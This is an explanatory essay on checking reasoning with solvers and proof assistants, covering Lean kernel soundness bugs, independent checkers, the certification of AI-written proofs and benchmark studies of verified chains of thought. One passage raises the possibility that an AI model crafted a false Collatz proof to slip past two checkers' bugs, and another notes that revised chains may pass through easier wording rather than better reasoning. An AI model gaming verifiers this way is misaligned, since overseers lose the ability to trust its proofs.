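For arguments in prose, treating unstated facts as unknown is usually safer. If a record is complete, the checker can add that as an explicit premise, such as "Alice paid for no other farm work in 2016 or 2017", which needs vetting like any other premise. Z3 can then establish that the exclusion applies to Bob's work, and a reader can see what the answer assumes.

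## What must be trusted in the executor

A solver's answer about Alice's farm work depends on the solver as well as on the premises. An executor's verdict is right only if four things hold:

- The rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.
- The program applies those rules correctly.
- The program receives the formulas and settings that the user meant to check.
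- The run finishes.

A program that inferred "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A" would break the first condition and wrongly conclude that Alex lacks access. Breaches of the second condition are usually less obvious. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check for oversized numbers in cvc5, a widely used SMT solver. The error could undermine proofs that a cryptographic program works as intended.

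An "unsatisfiable" verdict requires more trust in the solver than a counterexample does. A reader can check a counterexample by hand, but "unsatisfiable" means that none exists, and a faulty solver may have missed one. Some solvers can write a proof of this verdict for a separate program to check.

For a short step in a chain of thought, a wrong verdict is much more likely to come from a mistranslation than from a bug in the solver. Bugs matter more when a proof is millions of lines long and nobody has read it.

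### Why some checks never finish

When a solver returns "unknown", the user still has to decide what to do with the step. A checking system that treats "unknown" as a failure rejects valid steps that are hard to prove, while one that treats it as a pass can accept a false step that is too complicated for the solver to decide.

Better solvers return "unknown" less often, but none can avoid it altogether. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide every question of entailment in first-order logic. A modern version of Turing's argument starts by showing that no program can always tell whether a given program eventually stops. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about D.

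Any program can be described in logic by premises that give its starting state and how each state leads to the next. These premises entail "the program reaches a stopped state" exactly when the program stops. If a solver could decide every entailment, it could therefore decide, like H, whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

The problem arises only when the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that whenever first-order premises entail a conclusion, a finite proof leads from one to the other. A program that tries all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find it. If the premises do not entail the conclusion, the search may go on forever, and an observer cannot always tell whether it will.

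Many smaller classes of formulas avoid the problem. The Alex example uses only three properties (being an engineer, being a manager and having access), which distinguish at most eight kinds of person. If an inference using only these properties has a counterexample, it has one with at most eight people, so a program can check every possible case up to that size. Charlie's case combines arithmetic with "for every", and no program can decide all formulas of that kind. Z3 still settles this one at once, because it only has to apply the general premise to Charlie in 2023.

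In *We have proof automation now* (2026), the programmer Adam Langley describes a practical difficulty with F*, a programming language that passes claims about a program to an SMT solver. This works for simple claims, but it is easy to write a claim that keeps the solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. Regular users learn to guess what the solver can handle and write their programs accordingly.

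### Lean's kernel

A proof assistant can avoid this search because somebody supplies the proof and the program only has to check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

Lean users write proofs in fairly compact code. A component called the elaborator expands this code into a proof term, which spells out every step, and the kernel checks the term. The elaborator is large, and users can extend it with their own programs, so Lean's design does not rely on it. If the elaborator builds a faulty term, the kernel should reject it.

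The kernel's rules come from type theory, in which every object has a type and a statement is the type of its own proofs. Bertrand Russell developed an early version after finding a contradiction in careless reasoning about sets. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. Type theory treats an expression like this as a syntax error. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner as reassurance that such rules are sound. Werner translated a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in that logic would also be a contradiction in the extended set theory.

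The kernel protects users only if they look at its result. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem to indicate that it is proved. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a short piece of nonsense, because of a bug outside the kernel in a function for cutting up text. Lean's reference manual recommends stricter checks for "malicious" proofs, a category that includes any unreviewed AI-generated proof.

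### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The kernel can fail too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Lean accepted the proof only because of a bug in the kernel.

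In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (1 August 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes how the bug was found and fixed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so the bug made it possible to "prove" any theorem. The developers produced a fix within an hour of the report. The kernel had omitted a check on certain complicated definitions, so the fault was in the program rather than in Lean's logic.

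Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs to a file and running other checkers on it. One of these, nanoda, is a separate program that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It performed the check that the kernel omitted, but a week-old version also accepted the Collatz proof because of an unrelated bug that Bailey's project had just fixed.

A second checker gives strong protection against accidental errors. If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. This calculation does not apply if an author searches for a proof that gets past both. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

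Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He would rather have a smaller kernel. Isabelle derives its data types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, which is laborious but keeps them outside the kernel, where they cannot cause a contradiction. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few by Paulson's account, and he recommends the even simpler HOL Light and HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

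Two days later, de Moura reported evidence in favour of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. But a later Lean release note describes another false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted. A second checker therefore reduces the risk without removing it, and Paulson's argument for keeping kernels small still applies.

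### A checker with its own proof

By December 2026, Lean had 36 checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) argues that the real remedy was a checker proved never to accept a false statement. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, first tried a less ambitious checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

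His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every run and shows that it never accepts a proof of False. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof matches each type that con-leche accepts with a set, and each object of that type with a member of the set. False has no proofs, so its set is empty. An accepted proof of False would correspond to a member of that empty set, which is impossible.

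This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof. It also rules out an inconsistency in Lean's logic itself, provided that the set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler that turns it into machine instructions, which might have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust as con-ron, and used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers, so a proof that both programs accept is well protected against compiler bugs. Lean now includes both, and one command runs them alongside the official kernel and two other checkers.

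One of those two is lean4lean, an older project by Mario Carneiro. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on the project, starts from the view that people will make mistakes in both theory and code, so they need a process that prevents or corrects them. The program closely follows the official kernel and had copied the Collatz bug. Carneiro had not yet verified that part, and de Moura writes that completing the verification would have exposed the bug.

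### Buzzard's remaining questions

Even a perfect checker does not settle what a large collection of Lean code proves. On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard asks first whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and second whether the code compiles.

Checking whether a very large proof compiles can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled there.

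Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* explains that this is prudent because a Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation and may read or change other files.

Successful compilation is also not enough. The questions in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* include whether the build compiles the file that contains the main theorem and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. If an author added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, they could then prove it in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

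Buzzard's last two questions are whether the code proves the correct statement and whether the proof is valid. A program called comparator helps with both. It takes one file with only the intended statement and another with the proposed proof. According to Lean's documentation, it guarantees that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. This guarantee holds only if the kernel is correct and the submitted code cannot escape from its sandbox. Comparator alone therefore did not protect against the July bug, according to the release note from Lean (2026).

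Export files and external checkers also have to handle increasingly large proofs. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura writes that the current approach will not scale that far and checkers will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it against Buzzard's four questions.

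Specialists in Lean and number theory settled the first one by carefully reading the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib. The statement is that every complex number where the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. The formal version also excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value. Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there because Lean requires a function to have a value at every input. A reader has to know conventions like this to judge whether the statement is right.

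Computers settled the other three. Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same export file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules (separate files of code) compiled, and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the compiled copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. This ruled out someone having altered a definition to make the theorem easier.

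To check that the code proved the correct statement, the community wrote a file that contained only the Riemann hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in that file.

The last criterion was that the proof is valid. The communities ran their checks on an export of about 62 GB, which contains no code that could run and interfere with the result. Sutherland also ran some checkers on the compiled modules. These were his results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

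| Checker | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled modules | Accepted all of them |
| Official kernel | Export | Still running |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all of them, five only after a rerun |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Export | Declined |

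The five reruns were for modules that had reached lean4lean's default step limit, and they passed when Sutherland raised it. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Like a solver's "unknown", neither result counted against the proof. By the certification the next day, the official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the export.

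### Who checks the checker

The proof that con-leche is reliable is itself a Lean proof, and the official kernel checked it. That kernel has had bugs. Another checker could examine the same proof, but then the same doubt would apply to that checker, its compiler and the computer it runs on. No number of checks removes the need to trust something, but each further check, unlike the premises that Achilles keeps adding in Carroll's dialogue, provides some evidence because it could have found a mistake.

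Mathematics has a similar limit. Con-leche's proof assumes that a particular set theory is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory could prove it, but people would then have to trust the stronger theory.

Practitioners stop checking at a base that is small enough to inspect and that many people have tried to break. Mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction in its standard axioms. A kernel is small enough for different people to write their own versions in different languages and compare the results. If Alpöge's proof is invalid, every checker that accepted it must have a fault that let it through, including two whose algorithm has been proved correct. This is far less likely than a fault in one program, even though two checkers wrongly accepted the Collatz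 proof.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts results that Lean has verified, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). By his standard, a mathematician knows that a theorem is true only after studying it and becoming personally convinced. Few people could meet that standard for a 17-million-line proof. But anyone with about 50 GB of memory can download the exported proof and run con-leche on it, without having to trust Alpöge or the people who certified his work.

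## How much reasoning passes, and why the rest fails

When a step of ordinary reasoning fails a check, the cause is nearly always the input to the solver rather than an error in the solver itself. Zhang and colleagues collected 6,129 answers to logic problems from three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and sent the formal steps to two SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5. In 654 of 31,588 attempts, the input was unusable, usually because a formula was malformed. The two solvers agreed on all of the other 30,934, finding that 18,734 steps followed from what they cited and 12,200 did not. The proof assistant Isabelle, which works differently, confirmed all but two of these verdicts and contradicted none.

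### Pass rates on three kinds of text

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT on logic puzzles, questions about biomedical abstracts and questions about US tax law, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last two columns of this table are derived from the others.

| Problems | Chains that pass | Right answers among passing chains | Right answers among all chains | Right answers whose chain passes | Right answers among failing chains |
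|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 56% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 26% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 17% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues call the second figure in each row "precision". It counts right answers rather than valid reasoning, so a chain that passes despite a bad step is still a success if its answer is right.

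Passing the check is much stronger evidence that an answer is right in some subjects than in others. On ProofWriter, 94% of chains that pass have the right answer, compared with 61% of those that fail. On BioASQ the figures are 84% and 80%, so the check's result is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

The pass rate probably falls because the texts leave more for the model to fill in. ProofWriter's puzzles spell out their facts and rules in short sentences generated from templates. A biomedical abstract reports findings, and the reasoner must use background knowledge to connect them to the question. Tax law has explicit rules, but the reasoner must still establish that the facts of a case fit the statute's terms. Each of these connections needs a premise, and the most common failure in VeriCoT was a step for which it found no sufficient premises.

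The pass rate for individual steps may fall less sharply than the rate for whole chains, since one bad step fails the whole chain. If every chain had five equally difficult, independent steps, these pass rates would correspond to 85%, 76% and 69% per step.

The pass rate also depends on how lenient the checker is. When Feng and colleagues stopped VeriCoT from supplying premises, it passed 3.3% of the chains on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Explanation-Refiner, an earlier method they adapted for comparison, passed 14.8%, 1.5% and 6.8%. The higher rates VeriCoT reaches when it supplies premises are useful only to the extent that those premises are acceptable.

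Feng and colleagues then let the model revise the chains that had failed. The pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but the share of correct answers barely changed, going from 75.8% to 74.1%, from 81.4% to 82.0% and from 80.0% to 81.4%, respectively. Some of the revised chains may fill real gaps, while others may just use wording or premises that pass more easily.

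### Where human-written proofs fail

People's reasoning often fails such checks too. Ansari and Liza examined P-FOLIO, a collection of derivations that people wrote for the logic problems in FOLIO. Each step states a claim and cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. The premises come with formulas but the steps do not, so o3-mini translated the steps into formulas. Z3 then tested whether each step followed from what it cited.

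Of 871 derivations, Ansari and Liza could use only 386. They dropped three because the official answer was "uncertain", 105 because a program could not read the formulas, and 23 because the formulas supported the official answer only with a bracket added or removed. In the largest group they dropped, 354, the formulas were readable but the premises did not entail the official answer. For 208 of these, a program found a likely cause, such as a predicate in the conclusion that appears in none of the premises. The results below therefore cover only the cleaner derivations.

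The 386 derivations contain 1,514 steps:

| Result | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited premises or steps | 1,075 |
| Follows from the problem's full premises, but not from what it cites | 191 |
| Does not follow even from the full premises | 39 |
| Cites a missing step, or has another structural fault | 66 |
| Has no usable translation | 143 |

Of 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) passed, 173 contained a failed step, and 11 had no failed step but did not establish the answer. Of the steps Z3 tested, 82.4% passed, and a derivation has about four steps on average. If failures were independent, 46% of four-step derivations would pass, so a pass rate of about half is unsurprising even though most steps pass. The criterion covers only translated steps, so a derivation can pass with a step that Z3 never tested.

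Of the 230 steps that failed Z3's test, 191 followed once the solver had all the premises. The annotator had usually cited too few. For example, the derivation about Heinrich Schmidt omitted the premise that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza did not read these 191 steps, so some may give a mistaken reason for a claim that happens to follow.

They did read the other 39, and found 21 reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the dataset's own formulas. These are examples of each:

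- **Reasoning:** A premise denies that the song "As It Was" by Harry Styles is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is neither. But denying that two things are both true leaves open that one of them is. The song is in fact from 2022, but the premises do not establish that it isn't from the 12th century.
- **Translation:** The dataset's formula for "Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program" treats "Wildfeed" as a property. o3-mini treated it as the name of a thing, so "Wildfeed is a program" failed although it follows from the sentence.
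- **Dataset:** A premise describes Bob as a businessman, but its formula describes him only as a business person. The step "Bob is a businessman" therefore failed.

Only 21 of the 230 failures, or 9%, were confirmed reasoning errors. This matters when researchers use human-written derivations as an answer key, because a model that disagrees with the key may be right. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin) reports the same problem in ProofWriter. Its system, which translates reasoning into formulas for Z3, sometimes gave a definite answer where the official answer was "unknown", and it was right in the cases checked by hand.

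### Faithful translations among the passes

Ansari and Liza also took a random sample of 50 passing steps and compared each translation with the original claim. They judged 46 of the translations (92%) faithful. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 81.2% to 96.8%.

The 92% figure is for one step, and a chain needs several. If errors are independent, the chance that all five translations in a five-step chain are faithful is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. The ends of the confidence interval give 35% and 85%. Errors in one problem may also cluster, for instance because several steps use the same awkward predicate. Without assuming independence, the share of five-step chains with no translation error could be anywhere from 60%, if no chain has more than one error, to 92%, if every chain with an error has errors in all five steps.

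An unfaithful translation doesn't always produce a false pass. Three of the four errors made the claim stronger, for example by reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". If the stronger claim follows from the premises, so does the original. But a later step that relies on the stronger formula can conclude something the original sentence would not support. The fourth error changed the meaning of the claim and could have produced a misleading pass directly.

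The audit covered only the translations of the steps. A pass also depends on the formulas for the premises, which Ansari and Liza took from the dataset. Brunello and colleagues audited FOLIO and found that many of those formulas are wrong, although the filtering before this test will have removed some of them.

### Training models to pass

Zhang and colleagues used problems that came with formal premises, and they report the share of steps that pass rather than the share of whole chains, so their figures are not comparable with VeriCoT's. Each pair of figures in this table is for the original model and the same model after PROOF-R1 training on ProverQA, a set of logic problems.

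| Model and test problems | Right answers | Steps that follow from what they cite | Steps that also fit the rule they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProverQA | 46.3% → 54.0% | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8% → 89.3% | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% | 38.9% → 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% | 51.8% → 85.5% |

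Seeing more proofs does not fully explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-Z1-9B to imitate example proofs instead, 74.4% of its answers were right, 83.0% of its steps followed and 57.2% fitted their rules.

In the FOLIO row, Qwen3-8B answered 88.9% of the problems correctly before training, although more than a third of its steps did not follow from what they cited. Training raised answer accuracy by two percentage points and the share of valid steps by 18. Even after training, if steps failed independently, only 38% of five-step proofs would have no failed step.

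On ProverQA, two methods that call Qwen3-8B several times per problem got slightly more answers right than PROOF-R1, but a smaller share of their steps passed. The better choice of system may therefore depend on whether a developer cares more about right answers or checkable proofs.

### Solvers compared with a model's own judgement

A formal check is worth its cost only if it does better than asking a model whether the reasoning holds. Pei and colleagues compared the two on REVEAL, a collection of chains of thought whose logic human annotators had already judged. They sampled 120 questions from each of two sources and tried both methods with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. In FoVer, the model writes the premises, any common knowledge it considers necessary and the conclusion as Python code, and Z3 decides whether the conclusion follows. These are the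 shares of verdicts that matched the annotators':

| Source of the questions | Model | Model judges directly | FoVer | FoVer, only where the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-4o | 55.0% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| MuSiQue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 78.3% | 84.7% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| StrategyQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 68.3% | 82.8% |

FoVer did better than the models' direct judgement on MuSiQue, whose questions ask for specific facts in precise language. When the models judged this reasoning directly, they often rejected valid steps, sometimes because they confused whether a claim was true with whether it followed. StrategyQA's questions are vaguer. One chain of thought contains the phrase "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which has several possible readings. FoVer did worse than direct judgement there, largely because Pei and colleagues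 counted it as wrong whenever its code did not run. Its accuracy was higher when the code did run, but those cases may have been easier.

Adding common knowledge helped on REVEAL, where it raised Claude's accuracy on the StrategyQA questions from 53.3% to 68.3%. It slightly hurt results on ProofWriter, whose puzzles often contradict the real world, so the added facts could make the premises inconsistent.

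Zhong and colleagues measured something different for VeryTrace: how many final answers were right after the model had up to five attempts to satisfy the checker. They compared it with two other ways of having a model check its own work. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its draft answer, and Natural Program is Ling and colleagues' format of numbered premises and steps. These are the results when Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking did all the work:

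| Problems | Model alone | Natural Program | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 36.0% | 58.3% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The mathematics test had only 30 problems, so the rise from 83.3% to 90.0% is two more right answers. The gain is far larger in route planning, where the rules are easy to run as code. On CLUTRR, where a judge model does nearly all of VeryTrace's checking, Chain-of-Verification did just as well.

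To measure how much the programs contributed, Zhong and colleagues replaced them with a judge model. The number of right answers fell from 27 to 25 in mathematics and from 271 to 260 out of 300 in route planning. Much of VeryTrace's benefit therefore seems to come from restating the reasoning in a structured form and revising it, and the programs seem to add less. VeryTrace also raised Llama-3.3-70B's right answers in mathematics from one to eight, but the stronger Qwen model did the translating and judging in that test, so some of the gain may come from Qwen.

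### Proving some steps and leaving the rest

FoVer translates a whole argument at once, so one malformed formula can make the entire check fail. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes a hybrid system that avoids this by translating each step separately. A language model writes a proof in steps and gives a verdict of "true", "false" or "uncertain". The theorem prover Prover9 then tests whether each translated step follows from what it cites. The system sets aside steps that fail, without counting them against the model. If the verdict was "uncertain", the system tries to prove or refute the conclusion from the original premises and the steps that passed. It does not change a verdict of "true" or "false".

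They tested five commercial models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash). The table gives the average share of right answers. Logic-LM is an earlier system that translates the whole problem for a solver.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Whole problem translated | Logic-LM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA, hard problems | 65.0% | 71.5% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
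| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 81.6% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |

The hybrid outperforms Logic-LM by 5.3 percentage points on FOLIO (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.5) and by 4.9 on ProverQA. It has no advantage over whole-problem translation on ProofWriter, whose simple sentences rarely cause translation problems.

Most of the prover's gain comes from cases where the model stops reasoning too early. On ProverQA, models answered "uncertain" 47.4% of the time, often after deriving facts that would have helped settle the question. Across all 4,085 runs, the prover changed 326 wrong answers to right ones and 19 right answers to wrong ones.

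However, the hybrid does not certify its answers. When a model answers "true" based on steps that all fail, the system still returns "true". A step can also pass while relying on an earlier step that failed, because the published procedure tests each step only against what it cites. The system may then use that step to settle the conclusion. PROOF-R1's checker prevents this.

### Right answers with missing grounds

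A step can follow from what it cites even though the argument leaves out something it needed to address. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such omissions in decisions that apply written rules to a case, such as whether a policy covers a claim or whether a basketball trade is allowed. For each case, a reference lists the conditions the answer should assess, the rules and evidence that bear on them, and how they combine. A language model extracts the claims from a chain of thought, and a program compares them with the reference. The resulting labels agreed with three experts' combined judgements on 87% of a sample of responses.

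Six models with public weights produced 86,784 responses. On average, 40.2% of their correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The share ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In one example, two chains of thought lead to the correct rejection of an insurance claim. The first bases the rejection on a missed deadline and fails to account for a valid waiver. The second accounts for the waiver and bases the rejection on the policy not covering the loss.

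This standard is stricter than entailment. If lack of coverage is enough to reject a claim, an argument that mentions only coverage is valid, but it counts as incomplete if the reference also requires a finding about the deadline. The 40.2% therefore includes both valid arguments that omit a required finding and mistaken ones. Telling the models to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the figure by only about two percentage points.

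Judge models were poor at noticing the omissions. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 existing evaluators correct answers, some with complete grounds and others with incomplete grounds. The best evaluator ranked a random complete answer above a random incomplete one 57.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56.0%. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the completeness labels reached 69.2%, compared with 58.9% for the same model trained only on whether answers were right. A reference list makes the omissions much easier to find, but someone has to write one for each case.

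### What a pass and a failure mean

A pass shows that one set of formulas follows from another. Zhang and colleagues list four further conditions for the original premises to entail the answer: the formulas are faithful, the premises are consistent, no step relies on itself or a later one, and the software works. For the answer to be true, the premises must also be true. These conditions are nearly met when the text has explicit rules and the premises are supplied, but when a model wrote half the premises of a biomedical argument, a pass mainly yields a list of assumptions for someone to review.

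A failure establishes less, because it shows only that the check did not succeed. Not every failed step should be reported as a reasoning error, and the share that are errors depends on how common errors are. In a separate test on simple arithmetic problems, where about half of the chains were flawed, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed chains and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. If only one chain in ten were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, about 1% of accepted chains would be flawed, but 53% of rejected chains would be sound.

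A few further tests can narrow down the cause of a failure:

| Further test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add the problem's other premises | The step now follows | It cited too little |
| Translate the step again independently | The new formula passes | One of the translations is wrong |
| Test the negation of the step | The premises entail it | The step is false if the premises are true and the formulas faithful |
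| Compare the solver's counterexample with the text | The text rules it out | A premise is missing or mistranslated |
| Compare the solver's counterexample with the text | The text allows it | The step does not follow |

The last comparison reveals different faults in two of Ansari and Liza's examples. For the step about Bob, the solver can return a situation in which he is a businesswoman. The text calls him a businessman, so the fault is in the formula. For the step about Harry Styles, the solver can return a situation in which "As It Was" is a 12th-century song but not classical music. The premises are consistent with this absurd situation, so the annotator's inference is invalid.

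## What a correctness check cannot see

An argument can pass every test described so far and still be very hard to follow. Clarity is how easily the intended reader can follow an argument and see why each step holds. An executor that works from formulas cannot measure it, for this reason:

1. The executor receives only formulas, so its verdict depends on nothing else.
2. A faithful translation keeps what the sentences mean and drops how the writer worded them. Two wordings of one argument can therefore have the same formulas.
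3. One of those wordings can be much clearer than the other.
4. The same formulas get the same verdict, so the executor cannot rank the clearer wording higher.

A more powerful solver would not help distinguish two texts with the same formulas. Any calculation on the formulas alone gives both texts the same result, whether that result is a pass, a mark out of 100 or a list of errors.

### One proof in two wordings

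The earlier proof that Alonzo does not harm animals can read like this:

> Anyone who feels empathy or has compassion provides care. Alonzo has compassion, so he provides care. He also loves wildlife, and anyone who loves wildlife and provides care helps animals, so he helps animals. He either helps animals or harms them, but not both, so he does not harm them.

It can also read like this:

> Anyone with empathy or compassion provides care. Alonzo has compassion, so he provides care. He also loves wildlife, and anyone who loves wildlife and provides care helps animals, so he helps animals. Since he either helps animals or harms them, but not both, he does not harm them.

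Both versions contain the same five premises and the same three conclusions, in the same order. With ∨ for "or", either one translates into this:

1. ∀x ((Empathy(x) ∨ Compassion(x)) → Care(x))
2. Compassion(alonzo)
3. So Care(alonzo)
4. LovesWildlife(alonzo)
5. ∀x ((LovesWildlife(x) ∧ Care(x)) → Helps(x))
6. So Helps(alonzo)
7. (Helps(alonzo) ∨ Harms(alonzo)) ∧ ¬(Helps(alonzo) ∧ Harms(alonzo))
8. So ¬Harms(alonzo)

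A solver confirms all three conclusions. The second version is hard because the reader has to work out what "it", "that" and "the other" refer to in the middle of a 65-word sentence. The translator has to do this work too, but the formulas don't show it.

The solver also doesn't check how readable the formulas are. Replacing "Care", "Helps" and "Harms" with P1, P2 and P3 throughout would make the list harder for a person to follow, but it wouldn't change the verdict.

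All this assumes that the translation is faithful. Translators probably make more mistakes with obscure sentences, so disagreement between several independent translations could be a sign of poor writing, though an unreliable one. A strong model may translate the 65-word sentence correctly every time, while VeriCoT could not translate "there might be jurisdictional implications", which any lawyer can follow.

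### Three versions of the Riemann proof

Formal proofs vary in clarity too. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks of two Lean proofs of the same five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions. One is Alpöge's original, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November. The other is a "compact edition" that Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted five days later with colleagues and Claude. The theorem statements are identical, and both proofs passed.

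Sernau's team also posted a longer "readable edition". Its documentation includes a guide to the proof, whereas only one file in the original had any comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report on the shorter proofs.

| Version | Lines of code | Files | Checkers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million | 175,187 | Accepted |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 | 801 | Accepted |
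| Compact edition | About 76,000 | 792 | Accepted |

Unlike the two wordings about Alonzo, these versions differ in their formal content, so a program can tell them apart, for example by their length. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that crossed file boundaries, and then packed the result up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

But a proof's length is a poor guide to its clarity. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, and it is preferable partly because of its documentation, which doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. No mathematician had read the whole proof when the team released it, so its readability is still uncertain.

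The original came without a paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Readers therefore started building their own guides. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, links 107 definitions and theorems to the code, and sums up the proof in three stages:

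- Results from several areas of number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. This is the hard part.
- Analysis shows that the bound would fail if the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than ½, so there are none.
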